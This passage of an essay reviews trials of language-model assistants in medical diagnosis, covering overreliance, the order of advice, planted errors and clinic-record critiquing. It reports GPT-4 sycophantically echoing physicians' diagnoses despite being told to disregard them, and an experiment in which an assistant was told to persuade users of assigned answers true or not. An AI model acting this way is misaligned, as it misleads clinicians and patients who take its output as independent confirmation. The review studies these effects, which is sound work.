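The largest gap since then comes from a trial with members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one written medical scenarios to treat as their own. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three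 groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
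| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop happened during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 the participant's opening message left out facts the model needed. The second drop happened when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% of conditions relevant. Woods thought designers were too quick to leave both supplying the facts and filtering the answers to the user.

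The last row may exaggerate the loss, because some participants may have read about a condition without listing it. The gap was also smaller for the course of action, where the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%. But these points do not easily explain the comparison with the control group. People who used no model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one, and chose the right course of action about as often.

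Relying on an assistant also has drawbacks for physicians, though smaller ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before a language model answers, and then cites what it found. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and citations, produced using Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

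By the study's counts, CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so its own accuracy was 87.5%. The physician had started with the right answer in 48 of those 92 decisions and with a wrong one in the other 44. Physicians with CORA were much more accurate than physicians alone, but about five points less accurate than CORA alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, came closest to eliminating the gap. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its diagnoses with the physician's and comment on both, then tested it with 70 American physicians on the written cases Goh and colleagues had used. With GPT-4's help, physicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the physician or GPT-4 answered first. Without it, they scored 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

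Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the tailored instructions. They may be right, but participants' greater experience with generative AI may also have contributed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used it, compared with 8% in the later one. Even with this program, which was built for collaboration, participants working with the model did not outperform the model alone.

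Other trials have compared assisted physicians mainly with unassisted ones, and have often found a benefit. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomized 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals, 76 of whom finished. Those who could use RaDaR, a fairly small model trained on rare diseases, were 21 percentage points more accurate than those who had only internet search. The literature summary in *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published this year also find that clinicians do better with a language model than without one on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects vary widely and many of the studies are at risk of bias. It also reports that in a later trial by Goh's group on managing patients, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4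 alone.

None of this contradicts the prediction, which compares the pair with the machine alone. A hospital that has already decided to keep its physicians will care more about whether the assistant improves their work, which it usually does on written cases.

### Whether the physician or the model answers first

In the flight-planning experiments, an early suggestion changed how closely pilots examined a route. Everett and colleagues directly tested the effect of the order of advice. The team included Eric Horvitz, who had built LookOut in the 1990s, and drew on older research into mixed initiative and into programs that critique a physician's plan.

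In one group, 27 physicians read GPT-4's analysis before writing their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote their answers first, pasted them into the program along with the case, and then revised them if they wanted to. The 75% score for physicians without the program comes from the second group's first answers.

Physicians did not score higher when they saw the model's analysis second. Those who saw it first scored three points higher overall, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. They scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

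This is evidence against a rule that the person should always answer first. It is weak evidence about the danger the pilots faced, because GPT-4 was usually right on these cases and the experimenters planted no errors. The flight planner's early suggestion had also helped when the route was good. A trial could settle the matter by showing some physicians a wrong diagnosis before they commit to their own and showing others the same one afterward.

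Whether the physician or the model went first affected the model's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's initial diagnoses with the model's supposedly independent list in 58 cases. All three of the physician's diagnoses were on the model's list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. The model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so.

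Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, a tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training on people's ratings of answers. Older critiquing systems did not have this problem. ONCOCIN, for example, worked out its cancer treatment plan from the protocol, regardless of what the oncologist proposed. A physician who pastes in a mistaken diagnosis and sees it on GPT-4's list may take the match as independent confirmation. Designers could reduce this problem by having the model finish its list before it receives the physician's answers.

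Still, after the physician read the second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### When the model's advice was wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the experimenters put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

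| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Both differences are highly significant, and training did not fully protect these physicians from the errors in the advice. But if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group must have got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered ones despite the advice, because 62% and 90.5% average out to 76%.

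The trial also had no group working without advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. If unaided physicians would have got 75% of these cases right, for example, a little over half of the drop from 90.5% to 62% would come from losing correct advice and the rest from being misled.

A model's natural errors also differ from planted ones because they tend to fall on cases that people find hard too, so users are least able to check the model's answers when it is wrong. In the CORA study, 73% of the physicians' initial answers were right when CORA was right, but only 52% were right when it was wrong.

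Where the physicians had started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases. Their view of the citations made a striking difference:

| CORA's answer was wrong and the physician's first answer was right | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| Physician judged that no citation supported CORA | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Physician judged that at least one citation supported CORA | 8 of 23 (35%) |

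Convincing citations may have led physicians to give up correct answers, but the numbers are small and the physicians rated the citations themselves. Those already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the high ratings might be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. An experiment could test this by randomly attaching good or bad citations to the same wrong answers.

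In a 2026 trial by Qazi's group, physicians did better when they were shown which of a model's answers to doubt. The trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. To set general expectations, the treatment group also saw a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they saw a numerical rating and a colored traffic light, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

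Help in spotting wrong answers was beneficial, as Sorkin and Woods's model would predict. But the errors were easy for the traffic light to flag, because the experimenters wrote them and other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could then be green.

Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that wrong AI suggestions led people to make wrong decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. In most of the conditions with suggestions, participants recruited online were more easily misled than experienced tutors, which suggests that knowing the subject gives some protection. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to a decision aid's display, including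 questions meant to make users reflect, and found that people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

The third prediction therefore gets only partial support. People often follow wrong advice from language models, and training and explanations do not reliably prevent this, but people also reject much of the wrong advice. Brittleness originally referred to cases a system could not handle, and an error that an experimenter inserts into an ordinary case is a poor substitute for such a case.

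### Comments on the clinician's own record

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried three kinds of computer help. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the first was a set of decision trees that produced reminders for a few common conditions. It could not handle the variety of patients who came in. The second used a language model, but clinicians had to ask for its feedback. The current version, AI Consult, reads the record as the clinician fills it in and comments without being asked.

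Like HyperCritic, the Dutch critiquing system, AI Consult works from the records clinicians already keep. But it uses GPT-4o, which reads free-text notes as well as coded entries, and it covers any health problem a patient brings to the clinic.

Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home, and she credits AI Consult with the catch. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. AI Consult's builders hope for results like this, but we can't know from one story how often they happen.

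The first large study covered about 40,000 visits and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment among clinicians who had the tool, but it was not randomized. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Those in the trial saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

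Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The adjustment could reverse the direction of the effect because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

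The records did improve when officers used AI Consult. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the program. Results for the treatment plan were similar. This is encouraging, but the program comments on the record, so the record would be expected to change whether or not patients got better care. Officers who used the program were no more likely, for example, to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever.

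The effect may have been modest partly because officers did not take much of the advice. The experts also examined 1,000 of AI Consult's red comments, which mark only the most serious concerns.

| Red comments, of 1,000 | |
|---|---|
| Experts rated the comment definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Experts rated it somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed it fully | 195 |
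| Officer followed it in part | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Experts thought the officer's decision to follow or not was justified | 284 |

Overreliance was evidently not the main problem here. Clinicians often override drug alerts too, but in this case a panel checked whether the advice was good.

The trial found no sign that comments on the clinician's own work do harm, although it was too small to detect rare harms. It cannot show that comments are safer than recommendations, because the control group had neither. That comparison would have required a third group that saw GPT-4o's suggested diagnosis and treatment before writing anything. Everett and colleagues came closer to it by varying whether the clinician or the program went first, but in both groups their program gave its own diagnoses as well as criticism.

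People still argue for the critiquing approach on much the same grounds as in the 1980s. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) objects to AI that will "recommend and defend" an answer, and prefers systems that give users evidence for and against their own hypothesis and leave the conclusion to them. This design is reasonable to try, but the blood bank experiments of the 1990s, with AIDA and its predecessor, are still better evidence for it than any of these trials of language models.

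### Why the older findings might not apply

Language models differ so much from MYCIN that the resemblance in results could plausibly be a coincidence.

Users now lead the dialogue. A technician talking to a chatbot can mention the rag around the pump shaft in the first sentence, ask why a seized motor is likely, or change the subject. This removes much of what Woods objected to in a consultation. But MYCIN's fifty questions, though tedious, made sure the program got the facts its rules needed, and nobody was responsible for that in Bean's study. Participants had the whole scenario in front of them but did not know which parts mattered. Of the 16 who began with too little information, seven added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

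Giving the user control therefore solved one problem but exposed another. A model that interviewed its user, as a doctor does, might do better than either arrangement. *Is That Clear?* (2026) examines one version, in which the model asks about the user's preferences before it answers. The study includes errors in parts of the decision that the questions covered and in parts they did not, which is a good way to test whether being asked makes people careless.

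Language models also cover far more diseases. INTERNIST-1 covered just over 500. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on cases of 3,727 rare diseases, and it ranked the right disease among its first five suggestions in 43% of early-stage cases and 70% of cases with decisive evidence. The idea of a case outside a program's rules hardly applies to a program like this.

But breadth has not made errors easier to predict. Two of Bean's participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An experienced user of an expert system could at least learn which subjects it did not cover, but a program's limits are much harder to learn when its answer can change with the wording of the question.

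Finally, a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, whereas an expert system's errors could be plainly absurd, such as diagnosing a man as pregnant or reporting that a turning motor had seized. Some of Bean's participants judged the advice by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because a model can argue for any answer. MYCIN, by contrast, could only display the rules it had used. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers instructed the assistant to persuade participants of an assigned answer, whether or not it was true, and to respond to their objections.

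Fluent answers can also carry useful cues if designers include them. *Is That Clear?* cites earlier findings that people rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty in the first person. It also cites findings that sources help people reject wrong answers, while explanations make them rely on the model more. The finding about sources is compatible with what happened with CORA, though the two seem to conflict. CORA's users were very good at rejecting wrong answers when they saw that the sources did not support those answers, but they had trouble when the sources seemed to fit.

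The change in cues therefore suggests that the older findings do apply to language-model assistants, because it makes wrong advice, if anything, harder to spot than it was in the 1980s.

### When overruling costs more than accepting

A stronger objection is that the user may no longer be a useful check. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.

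Suppose a physician with a 16% success rate replaces the model's answer with his own in 25 of 100 such cases. If he picks the 25 at random, he discards 15 correct answers and gets about 4 of the 25 right himself, so the number of correct answers falls from 60 to 49. If he replaces only wrong answers, it rises to 64.

The CORA figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale with real decisions. Physicians rejected CORA's answer 61 times when it was right and they had started out wrong, and kept their own answer 31 times when they had started out right and CORA was wrong. In six more cases they abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with. Copying CORA every time would have given them 36 more correct answers in 736. Counting only the wrong advice they accepted would not reveal this difference.

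epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an article whose four authors expect AI to work without a physician in some parts of care by 2030. They also think that AI alone may soon do better than physicians, or than physician-AI pairs controlled by the physician, at several basic tasks of medical reasoning. Two of the four have commercial interests in such care, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely, but those interests do not affect the arithmetic above.

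A model's score does depend on the facts it receives. In almost all these comparisons, the model received a complete written case that a person had prepared, as MYCIN did in 1979, so the score also reflects that person's work. GPT-4o found a relevant condition in 95% of Bean's scenarios when the researchers pasted in the text, but in only 66% when a participant conversed with it. RaDaR's accuracy on records from a Beijing hospital was 67% with the full text and 35% with only a list of coded symptoms. These drops are as large as many of the differences between models and physicians.

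In a clinic, the person who would overrule the model is usually the examining physician, who has information that was never entered and may see at once that an answer rests on a false premise. One of Everett's participants noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold. Spotting the error required no superior diagnostic skill, and the model accepted the physician's correction.

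This suggests that when the model is much better than the user at reasoning from the facts, the user should probably concentrate on checking that it has the right facts and seldom overrule its reasoning. None of these trials tested the effect of telling users to do this. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the answer, though, and people without medical training can find ways to test it. One of Bean's participants withheld a detail of the scenario and then used it to check the conditions that the model suggested.
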